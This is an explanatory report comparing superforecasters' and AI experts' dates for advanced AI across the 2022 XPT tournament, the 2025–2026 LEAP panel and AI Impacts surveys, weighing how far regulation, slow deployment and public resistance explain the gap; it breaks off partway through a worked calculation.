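# Why superforecasters and AI experts have given different dates for advanced AI, and how much regulation, slow deployment and public resistance explain

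## The two groups of forecasters and the three kinds of brake

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when computer systems will match people at most mental work, or of when they will change the economy on a very large scale. These two events may be years apart, and each forecasting question has its own definition of advanced AI. The dates also vary a good deal by type of forecaster. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, put advanced AI about 14 years later than a group of AI experts did.

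One explanation for the different dates is that both groups expect much the same technology, but the superforecasters expect laws, slow adoption and a hostile public to hold it back more. This is plausible because someone who has spent years predicting elections and treaties has watched institutions move slowly, and an engineer may not have. Whether it is true depends partly on who the forecasters were and what the organisers asked them.

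### What a superforecaster has proved

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses "superforecaster" for people who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, or did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Most qualified through the tournament. A company, Good Judgment Inc., keeps the list of superforecasters, and researchers recruit from it.

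In the IARPA tournament, several research groups competed on the same set of questions, which looked from a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). Participants gave probabilities, which are usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A 90% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not, so confident forecasts score well only if they are usually right.

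The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, won its forecasting tournament. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 on 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the simple average of a control group by 60%, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). Those figures are for pooled forecasts, and the control group was untrained people working alone, so they don't measure how much better one superforecaster is than a specialist. The evidence for individual skill is that superforecasters stayed accurate across several years of tournaments, whereas forecasters who had only been lucky would have drifted back towards the average.

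*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with an economist who helps run the Forecasting Research Institute, which produced most of the forecasts discussed here. As examples of what superforecasters had predicted well, Karger gives the winner of a foreign election, the price of gold, and whether a certain country would see protests. He adds that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. The arrival of advanced AI is a poor match for such questions because the answer may be decades away and there are no past cases to count.

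The only available check on whether the record carries over is partial. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall in their 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk either. The 38 questions covered several subjects besides AI, but the results still give readers little reason to trust one group over the other based on its record.

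### Who counted as an expert

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October that year. It had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post Williams co-wrote with the institute. Experts needed publications or a work history in one of the tournament's subjects, which included AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Two analysts sorted the applicants independently, and a third settled disagreements.

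The eighty experts were spread over several fields, with few in each; Karger recalls only about ten for nuclear weapons. AI experts were a minority of them, and "all experts" in the 2022 results includes specialists in nuclear war or disease. On the same question, the gap between superforecasters and AI experts can therefore differ from the gap between superforecasters and all experts.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited two figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, and many people in it worry about AI. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%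 of the superforecasters. One reader argued that specialists who volunteer for months of argument about human extinction are probably more open than their colleagues to unusual conclusions. This is a conjecture, since nobody tested the participants' personalities, but it offers a reason for part of the gap that has nothing to do with brakes or technology.

In 2025 the institute cast its net wider for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in June of that year. Murphy and colleagues recruited from four communities:

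- computer scientists, chiefly highly cited authors and the authors of top-rated papers at the leading AI conferences;
- industry staff, found through their contributions to frontier models or their jobs at heavily funded AI companies;
- economists, both prominent generalists and those who study the effects of new technology;
- policy researchers at think tanks and similar institutions.

The first three survey rounds drew 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

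An economist who studies automation counts as an expert in LEAP, and might well expect more deployment friction than an engineer would. The XPT and LEAP gaps therefore come from different kinds of experts as well as different years. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences among their four communities, which makes this less of a concern. They also found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the original target group, but giving those respondents less weight made no meaningful difference to the overall results. This is weak evidence about 2022, when the panel was far smaller and a higher share had some link to the movement.

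### How the two studies worked

XPT had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, with the expert teams mixing fields, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the fourth, each team studied other teams' forecasts and could update again. At every stage participants wrote rationales for their forecasts, which came to more than five million words in total.

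Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also received a random selection from 45 other questions, some of them on AI progress, and could answer more, so these questions drew fewer forecasts. Karger concedes that the organisers could not measure whether debate had drawn the sides together on these 45 questions, so they published only the final forecasts. On the extinction questions, where they could measure it, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts in four months.

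Several participants later blamed the format, citing slow comment threads, teams of mostly anonymous usernames, and notes that others had written in haste. The rationales may therefore not fully reflect what forecasters believed.

LEAP panellists work alone, without teams or debate. About once a month, each answers five or six questions and writes a rationale for each answer. The organisers pay experts $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy and for the best rationales. They plan to continue for at least three years and repeat earlier questions to track how the same people's forecasts change.

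In LEAP, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey and the median expert spent 44. About 47% of superforecasters' rationales were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. Longer answers tend to mention more factors of every kind, so counting how often each group mentions regulation or public resistance would favor superforecasters.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

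Ordinary forecasting tournaments pay people for being right, but a question about 2060 can't be scored for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) names this slow feedback as a main reason why normal tournaments are poorly suited to distant dangers. The XPT organisers offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other participants' forecasts accurately.

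The second half of that bonus uses reciprocal scoring, a method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021). The method divides forecasters into two independent teams and pays each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median, with smaller distances earning more. If forecasters expect the other team to be competent and to work hard, their best guess about that team's answer is their best guess about the truth.

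That condition can fail. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win only if their answers match. All three could write zero without doing any work, and none would gain by answering differently. Karger and colleagues show that these lazy outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one participant always works in earnest, and if everyone expects honest research to lead to the same answer. They also consider a forecaster who leaves out private information because the other team will not have it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, about 0.5%.

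In their test of the method, people randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with no accuracy incentive. This is good evidence that the method makes people try. But the test had to use questions whose answers could be checked, and the theory assumes that careful people will converge, which the two groups in XPT did not do. A superforecaster could earn the bonus by describing the experts' view correctly while keeping a later date of their own, so winning it doesn't show whose date is right.

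### Reading a median and a range

Suppose five people each name the year by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of having happened: 2035, 2040, 2046, 2060 and 2100. The median is the middle answer, 2046. The average is about 2056 because the one late answer raises it. If the last person changes 2100 to 2300, the average rises to about 2096, but the median is still 2046. Organisers prefer medians for this reason. In the following sections, "the gap" means the difference between two groups' medians.

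Each person is also unsure. The one who answered 2046 might give a 5th percentile of 2030 and a 95th percentile of 2120, meaning a one-in-twenty chance that the milestone arrives by 2030 and the same chance that it arrives after 2120. XPT participants gave 5th-to-95th percentile ranges on many questions, while LEAP usually collects the narrower 25th-to-75th percentile range.

A person's range is different from the spread of opinion within a group. Across the LEAP questions that recorded both, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation to individuals' own uncertainty and half to disagreement between them. Two medians can differ by some years even when the ranges around them overlap almost entirely.

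### Three kinds of brake

A non-technical brake is anything that delays a milestone other than the difficulty or cost of the technology. Karger's summary of the XPT debates includes several. Participants who worried less about AI were more confident that regulation or restrictions on data would interrupt progress, and that people would decline to use risky systems. But the summary is about danger more than dates, and it groups people by how worried they were, not by whether they were superforecasters. Research assistants also produced it by condensing a huge body of text. It is therefore only a reason to take seriously the idea that non-technical brakes help explain the different dates.

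**Development brakes** are laws, pauses or refusals that slow the building of AI systems. One example would be a ban on training with certain data. Biology has a precedent for a pause. In 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on some kinds of gene-splicing experiment, and the pause lasted until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975.

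**Deployment friction** is the time that organisations, rules and infrastructure take to put a working system to use. At the end of 2024, driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in some American cities, but they made only 0.27% of the country's ride-hailing trips. Operators had to obtain permits and build up fleets and depots city by city. Delays rarely have a single cause, and part of this one was technical, because a car that can drive in Phoenix may not be able to drive in snow.

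**Societal resistance** is opposition by the public, workers or professions. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, struck for nearly five months and won limits on how studios may use AI in writing scripts. No regulator was involved, and the limits did not depend on how good the software was. Where opposition leads to a statute, the delay counts as regulation, so that it is not counted twice.

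Chip prices and investment don't count here as any of the three brakes. Law and public opinion can affect both, since an export ban can make chips scarce and a backlash can frighten investors. But engineering and the expected return on capital affect them too, and forecasters can estimate them directly, as XPT participants did for the cost of the largest training run. The LEAP organisers also class investment and electricity as inputs to AI, separate from adoption. If every reason for expecting less investment or more expensive chips counted as a brake, any slow forecast would seem to confirm the explanation, and nothing could show it to be wrong. This rule undercounts the brakes somewhat, because a superforecaster who expects low spending as a result of coming regulation will appear to disagree about economics.

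Suppose both groups held identical views about the technology and its costs, and differed only in how much delay they expected from laws, slow adoption and public opposition. The years still separating their forecasts would be the part of the 14-year gap that the brakes explain, and the rest would come from disagreement about the technology and its costs. Nobody has run that experiment.

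## How large the gap is, and how it has changed since 2022

The 14-year figure comes from one question in the 2022 tournament. Forecasters named the year in which someone would first train, test and make public a single AI system that met four criteria:

- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which the questioner tries to expose it as a machine.
- It answers questions competently across diverse fields of expertise.
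- It does well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play or less.

Nobody has to sell this system or put it to work, so slow adoption could hardly delay the milestone. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post that Hadshar co-wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the forecasts for this question and for a second one, about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI.

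| | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain (AI) experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| People answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| People answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

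Each group's median lies well inside the other's range.

The probabilities given for the Bostrom question also imply dates. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures crosses 50% in about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for all experts, a gap of 21 years. If the yearly chance is instead constant between 2050 and 2100, the dates are about 2070 and 2053, a gap of 17 years. The gap in this tournament therefore ranges from 14 to about 21 years, depending on the question and the method of interpolation.

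### What nine experts can show

The AI experts' date of 2046 is the median of nine answers. If the nine were a random draw from the profession, a standard 95% interval for the profession's median would run from the second-earliest answer to the second-latest, leaving out only one person at each end. Five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, and under the same assumption even the full range of their answers would have only 94% coverage, because the chance that all five fall on the same side of the true median is 2 × (1/2)^5, or one in sixteen. The other expert median, also 2046, offers little independent support because the AI experts make up more than a third of that group.

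A follow-up survey gives some idea of how much the gap depended on which experts answered. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants again how likely it was that world output in any year before 2100 would exceed the previous record by more than 15%. The median was 25% among the five AI experts who answered in the tournament and 5% among the 23 who answered in the follow-up. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75% to 3%, so the gap between the two groups fell from about 22 percentage points to 2.

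The follow-up differed from the tournament in more than its number of participants, since it paid nothing for accuracy and had no team discussion. But superforecasters gave the same answer in both formats. ChatGPT also came out during the survey, though that would more likely have raised the experts' answers. The most likely reason the experts' answers fell is that the few who answered this question in the tournament expected more from AI than their colleagues did. The same may be true of the nine experts who gave dates for advanced AI, but nobody asked a larger group that question.

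The dates are also old, because forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the median date for high-level machine intelligence in a large survey of published AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. That one-year shift is almost as large as the gap between the two groups in XPT.

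### Superforecasters outside the tournament

Good Judgment ran a separate exercise at about the same time. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed a report on whether AI systems might seek power at humanity's expense. They worked alone at first, then moved to a shared platform where other superforecasters joined them and they could challenge one another. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023. The final median forecasts were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

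A straight line between the last two figures puts the 50% date at about 2085, 25 years later than the XPT superforecasters' date for advanced AI, even though the panel finished six months after ChatGPT's release. The later date doesn't necessarily reflect growing scepticism, because the same panel gave an 80% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced skills, make plans and understand their own situation. That is twice the probability it gave to AGI by the same year. The published spreadsheet doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how much more the forecasters thought the term required.

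The exercise had no outside experts for comparison, but Good Judgment labelled ten of the 21 original reviewers as AI experts. Before any discussion, the median forecast for the 2070 claim works out at 75% among those ten and 60% among the other eleven. Both groups included forecasts below 10% and forecasts of 90% or more. Among these reviewers, who had similar forecasting records, greater knowledge of AI went with somewhat higher forecasts but explained little of the disagreement.

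Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with very strong records, gave earlier dates for AGI than the XPT experts did. In January 2023 its members gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They defined AGI as a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who can consult specialists. ChatGPT explains only part of these early dates, because the team's previous estimate, from late 2022, was already 32% by 2042. Samotsvety (2023) cautions that members who think AI is important may have been more likely to take part, and 80,000 Hours makes the same point. Forecasters with accurate records have therefore given both very early and very late dates, so forecasting skill alone can't explain the XPT gap. Part of the gap must come from which skilled forecasters happened to answer.

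### The 2026 forecasts

The institute asked the panel of LEAP, its repeated survey, for an AGI date in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same post instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.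 That is a harder standard of performance, and AI could easily meet the two standards years apart.

The median expert answered 80% to the first part and 2050 to the second. Superforecasters also answered 80%, but their median year was 2047, so on this question their date is now three years earlier than the experts'.

The experts' date of 2050 for AGI applies only within the 80% of cases where the panel agrees before 2100, so the chance of agreement by 2050 is half of that, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Experts put the conditional 75% point at 2065, so the overall median falls around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, and it may not match any single panellist's view. The same adjustment would move the superforecasters' year later.

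The three-year difference is also small compared with the experts' own uncertainty. Their 25th to 75th percentile range runs from 2039 to 2065.

In the same wave, superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts on a more concrete question. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. Panellists forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 barely differed, at 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR had measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than one and a half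 doublings short of eight hours. The superforecasters' and experts' forecasts for the end of the year had nearly come true in May, so the superforecasters' earlier date for the eight-hour milestone looks better so far.

An earlier wave produced the same order. The median forecasts for when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute's summary called the superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the word. Many of those who gave early dates also argued that the result would mean little, because AI systems would be competing against a fixed 2024 baseline, on many data-heavy questions, with several new entries every two weeks. One respondent observed that, with enough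 attempts, one of them would eventually beat the baseline by chance.

Good Judgment's point is sound, even though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in playing down the prospect of software matching them. Superforecasters are practised at reading the exact wording of a question, and an early date may show only that they think the test is easy to pass. This caution matters less for the AGI question, where the definition is very hard to meet.

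### The only people asked twice

The best evidence that opinions have changed since 2025 comes from forecasts on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. In the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, LEAP panellists divided their probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

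The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' average expected levels fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2025, superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century", which the experts had favoured from the start. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

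The same people answered the same question both times, so a change in the panel's membership can't explain the shift, which was modest. About 74% of participants ended within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. The scale also doesn't distinguish between technology and adoption, so a superforecaster who raised their answer may have come to expect better technology by 2040 or quicker adoption of it.

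The later waves were on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, on catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and was on topics such as life expectancy and economic growth. The Wave 10 summary has no new dates for AGI, so Wave 8 remains the best guide to where the two groups now stand.

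### Why the two surveys cannot be subtracted

The differences between the surveys' dates are not a sound measure of how much either group changed its forecast. Between surveys, the superforecasters' date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the experts' date moved four years later, from 2046 to 2050.

The 2046 figure came from nine AI specialists, and LEAP surveys a different and much broader panel, so a later expert median in 2026 doesn't show that any AI researcher became more sceptical.

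The milestones differ as well, and LEAP's is much harder to reach. A system could pass a Turing test, answer exam questions, write short programs and play an Atari game without outperforming strong professionals in law, accounting and every other desk job. 80,000 Hours says the XPT question uses the same definition as Metaculus, a public forecasting site, but the Metaculus version also includes robotic skills, and one XPT team noted that the XPT question was easier. A stricter definition can lower a forecast even when the deadline is 20 years later. XPT superforecasters put a 20.5% chance on Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI existed, yet in the follow-up survey they gave only 13% to AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or a comparably profound transformation.

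The third difference works in the opposite direction. XPT did not ask participants to assume that the system would eventually exist, so those who doubted it could only give a very late date. One team recorded that its latest forecast was "never", because humanity might go extinct first. In LEAP, the 80% figure reflects such doubts, but the median year does not.

LEAP's harder milestone should push its dates later and its condition should pull them earlier, but nobody knows the size of either effect. For superforecasters, a rough correction for the condition would remove several of the 13 years, but the harder milestone probably hides a larger change. It is fairly safe to say that they now expect advanced AI sooner than their predecessors did in 2022. For experts, even the direction of the change is unclear.

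### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP's question is further complicated because forecasters were predicting a verdict by the panel. The Bostrom question has the same weakness, with Bostrom as the only judge, and one XPT team listed the difficulty of convincing him among the reasons the question might never resolve.

The blogger titotal described the problem in December 2025, using an earlier LEAP question about whether AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" when asked in 2030, not the probability of rapid progress.

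Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 20% to say so if it doesn't. The average expected vote is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is the best answer under the squared-error scoring that LEAP used, while 20% would be best under absolute-error scoring. Both differ from the forecaster's actual belief of 23%. titotal doubted that many panellists did this calculation, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, so the panel's answers are probably a mixture of replies to different questions.

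The institute corrected its wording, and the report now gives 23% as the expected share of the panel. Karger defended the format because researchers can score a forecast of what the panel will say, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. He said the format also separates a stubborn person's opinion from their view of the evidence, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still accurately predict what everyone else will say. He added that several other pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the rest of the report.

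titotal's answer to the second argument is that a single question can't do the separating. Someone who thinks progress is a coin toss and trusts the panel will give the same answer as someone who is confident about progress and thinks the panel votes at random. The remedy he proposed was to ask panellists directly how likely rapid progress is, and to add further questions that researchers can score.

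The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the worst of this because its first part asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so panellists had less reason to confuse a chance with a share of the vote. But their answers still depend on how long they think a panel that nobody has yet recruited will take to recognise AGI. A superforecaster who expects AGI in 2043 and thinks the panel will need four years should answer 2047. An expert who expects AGI in 2047 and allows three years should answer 2050. Their answers differ by three years, although their expectations about AI differ by four. The same three-year difference could as easily arise between two people who agree about AI and disagree only about the panel.

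### What "the gap" can mean now

In October 2022, superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than experts', but that difference rests on a few dozen people, only nine of whom specialised in AI. In 2026, larger and broader groups answered a harder question, and the superforecasters' date was three years earlier than the experts', a difference too small to be worth explaining. Because the groups and questions differed, these results don't show a single gap shrinking from 14 years to minus three. At most, they show that superforecasters were clearly later in 2022 and no longer are, on the questions LEAP has asked about AI's abilities.

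This casts doubt on the idea that superforecasters habitually add years for slow institutions. LEAP's milestone left more room for such delays than the XPT question did, because the system must be on sale at a limited price and a panel must accept that it qualifies. If superforecasters still allow more time than experts for these delays, they must also expect the technology itself to arrive enough sooner to cancel the difference. Otherwise, the habit was never strong, or it weakened after 2022, when both groups saw how quickly people adopted ChatGPT.

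## How a brake moves a forecast date

How much strict laws, slow companies and a hostile public should delay a forecast date depends on what the question counts as arrival. A forecaster who expects all three has no reason to add years to every AI forecast, because some milestones could arrive despite them.

### Which brakes can act on which milestone

The XPT question about advanced AI, as Hadshar quotes it, concerned a system "trained, tested, and publicly known of". If a company built a system in 2040 that passed all four tests and published the results, the milestone would arrive in 2040 even if regulators then barred the company from selling access for ten years.

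A brake delays this milestone only if it acts earlier, on the building or the testing. A legal limit on the computing power that companies may use for training would cause a delay, and so would a company's decision to stop. Public opposition matters here only if it leads to such a step, for example if voters win a moratorium or enough researchers refuse to do the work.

More brakes can act on LEAP's AGI question, which requires a product on sale and the panel's agreement. If a government required several years of safety trials before release, this milestone would come later. Slow adoption by customers still wouldn't delay it, because the definition requires only that the system can outperform strong professionals. A rule that a human must sign every legal opinion would also leave the date unchanged, unless panellists were slow to believe in an ability they had not yet seen in use.

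A milestone based on world output also depends on adoption. The XPT follow-up survey defined transformative AI as a year's world output passing the previous record by more than 15%. For that to happen, someone has to build capable systems, organisations have to rearrange their work around them, and workers and voters have to let them. A long enough delay at any of these stages delays the milestone.

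| Milestone | Development brake | Deployment friction | Societal resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT: one system passes four tests | Yes | No | Only by stopping the building |
| LEAP: a model completes eight-hour software tasks | Yes | No | Only by stopping the building |
| XPT: Bostrom affirms AGI | Yes | Little, though seeing AI in use might convince him sooner | Mostly by stopping the building |
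| LEAP: AGI is on sale and most panellists agree | Yes | Only delays before release | By stopping the building or the sale |
| LEAP: AI's level on the Technological Richter Scale in 2040 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XPT: world output rises more than 15% in a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 14-year gap comes from the first row. Slow deployment can't explain any of it, unless forecasters answered when AI would be used although the organisers had asked when it would exist. Societal resistance can explain part of it, but only by slowing development. So for this figure, the brake explanation is that superforecasters saw a larger chance than AI experts did of something slowing the building of AI.

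If superforecasters also allow more time than experts for institutions to adapt, the difference between the groups should grow from the top of the table to the bottom. The 2026 LEAP answers fit this weakly. Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for the software milestone and for AGI, but their average answer on the Richter scale was 0.17 of a level lower. That difference is small, and a forecaster can doubt that AI will reshape society for reasons unrelated to delay.

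### Forecasts that leave the brakes out

Several well-known expert forecasts exclude brakes because the forecasters were instructed to ignore them. One example comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers since 2016. The median date in its survey for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

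The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" excludes obstacles to deployment. Respondents also had to assume "that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes wars and economic collapse. This might also exclude a worldwide halt to AI research, but a respondent could reasonably think that an ordinary safety law is not a major disruption and still allow for it. The third instruction, which applied to narrower tasks such as folding laundry, excludes a company's self-restraint. AI Impacts called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to, and added: "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to."

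AI Impacts reported a 50% date of 2059 from the 2022 survey, assuming no major disruption. Also in 2022, XPT superforecasters gave 2060 for advanced AI, and the XPT question, as Hadshar reproduces it, contains no such condition. So AI researchers who had to ignore most brakes gave almost the same date as superforecasters who could include them. The researchers' milestone was harder, since "every task" includes physical work, which probably explains some of their late date. Despite the similar dates, the two groups may have expected technology to advance at different speeds.

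The AI Impacts surveys also contain something close to an experiment on the disruption clause. As AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes, some participants answered the question about high-level machine intelligence while others gave a date for the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The second question kept the instruction about feasibility but had no clause about disruption. The two milestones are nearly the same, yet the dates are very far apart:

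| Year of answers | High-level machine intelligence, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first two rows are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues recalculated the 2022 date as 2060. The third is from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio about the December 2024 survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

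Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the difference. AI researchers may have added years once they could count disruption, but the paper also gives several other possible explanations. Respondents to the second question first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back. Some may have included physical work in occupations but not in tasks, and others may have thought the question was about adoption, although the wording ruled that out. If AI researchers misread such an explicit instruction, some XPT forecasters could have made the same mistake with a question without one, and the 14-year gap could unintentionally include deployment friction.

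Question wording alone also changed the forecast dates in the surveys. Half of the 2023 respondents, chosen at random, gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half gave probabilities for dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. That 17-year difference is larger than the gap between superforecasters and experts in XPT.

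Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack expertise in the "non-technical factors that influence the trajectory of AI". The brake explanation depends on AI experts in general lacking this expertise. Grace and colleagues' survey can't test whether they do, because it instructed respondents to leave most of those factors out.

The AI Futures forecasts use a model to estimate when AI will automate coding, and then when it will outperform top human experts at virtually all mental work. Until mid-2026, the supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns. But the forecasters had hardly thought about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed that the dates did not allow for them. They have now agreed to forecast what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, because they think this is more informative than guessing how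 likely various slowdowns are.

That is a sensible choice for people who study the technology, but it affects how their dates compare with other forecasts. A superforecaster could agree with the AI Futures forecast on every technical matter and still give a later date because they also expect some regulation. The earlier confusion is also a reason to be careful with expert forecasts published without their assumptions about brakes, since several people can contribute to one figure while assuming different things about government action.

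Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates when the computing power for transformative AI will be affordable, also deliberately leaves out brakes. Hadshar quotes her warning that the model probably gives too high a probability in the very near term, when datasets, robustness testing or regulatory compliance could delay transformative AI even if the computing power were affordable. She expected the model to give too low a probability in the long term, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route by then. She was unsure which effect would be larger 10 to 50 years out, a period that includes both 2046 and 2060.

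Another approach is to forecast capability and use separately, because a single date could hide either one. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It also gives a 50% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI does half of those jobs, is under ten years. The gap includes the time taken by release, regulatory hurdles and training the system for particular uses. Adding the two medians puts the second milestone at about 2044, although medians do not add exactly.

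### Turning a brake into years

Suppose that, without the brake, the chance that a milestone has arrived by year *t* is F(*t*). A brake takes hold with probability *p* and delays arrival by *d* years. If it does not take hold, the chance of arrival by year *t* is still F(*t*). If it does, the milestone has arrived by year *t* only if it would otherwise have arrived by year *t* − *d*. The overall chance is therefore

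G(*t*) = (1 − *p*) × F(*t*) + *p* × F(*t* − *d*)

The following illustration takes the median answers of all the XPT experts as F in this formula and calculates the brake that would move their date from 2046 to the superforecasters' 2060. It is only an illustration because nobody in the tournament gave forecasts in this form.

1. Count years from 2022. The experts' 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile (2029, 2046 and 2097) become 7, 24 and 75 years.
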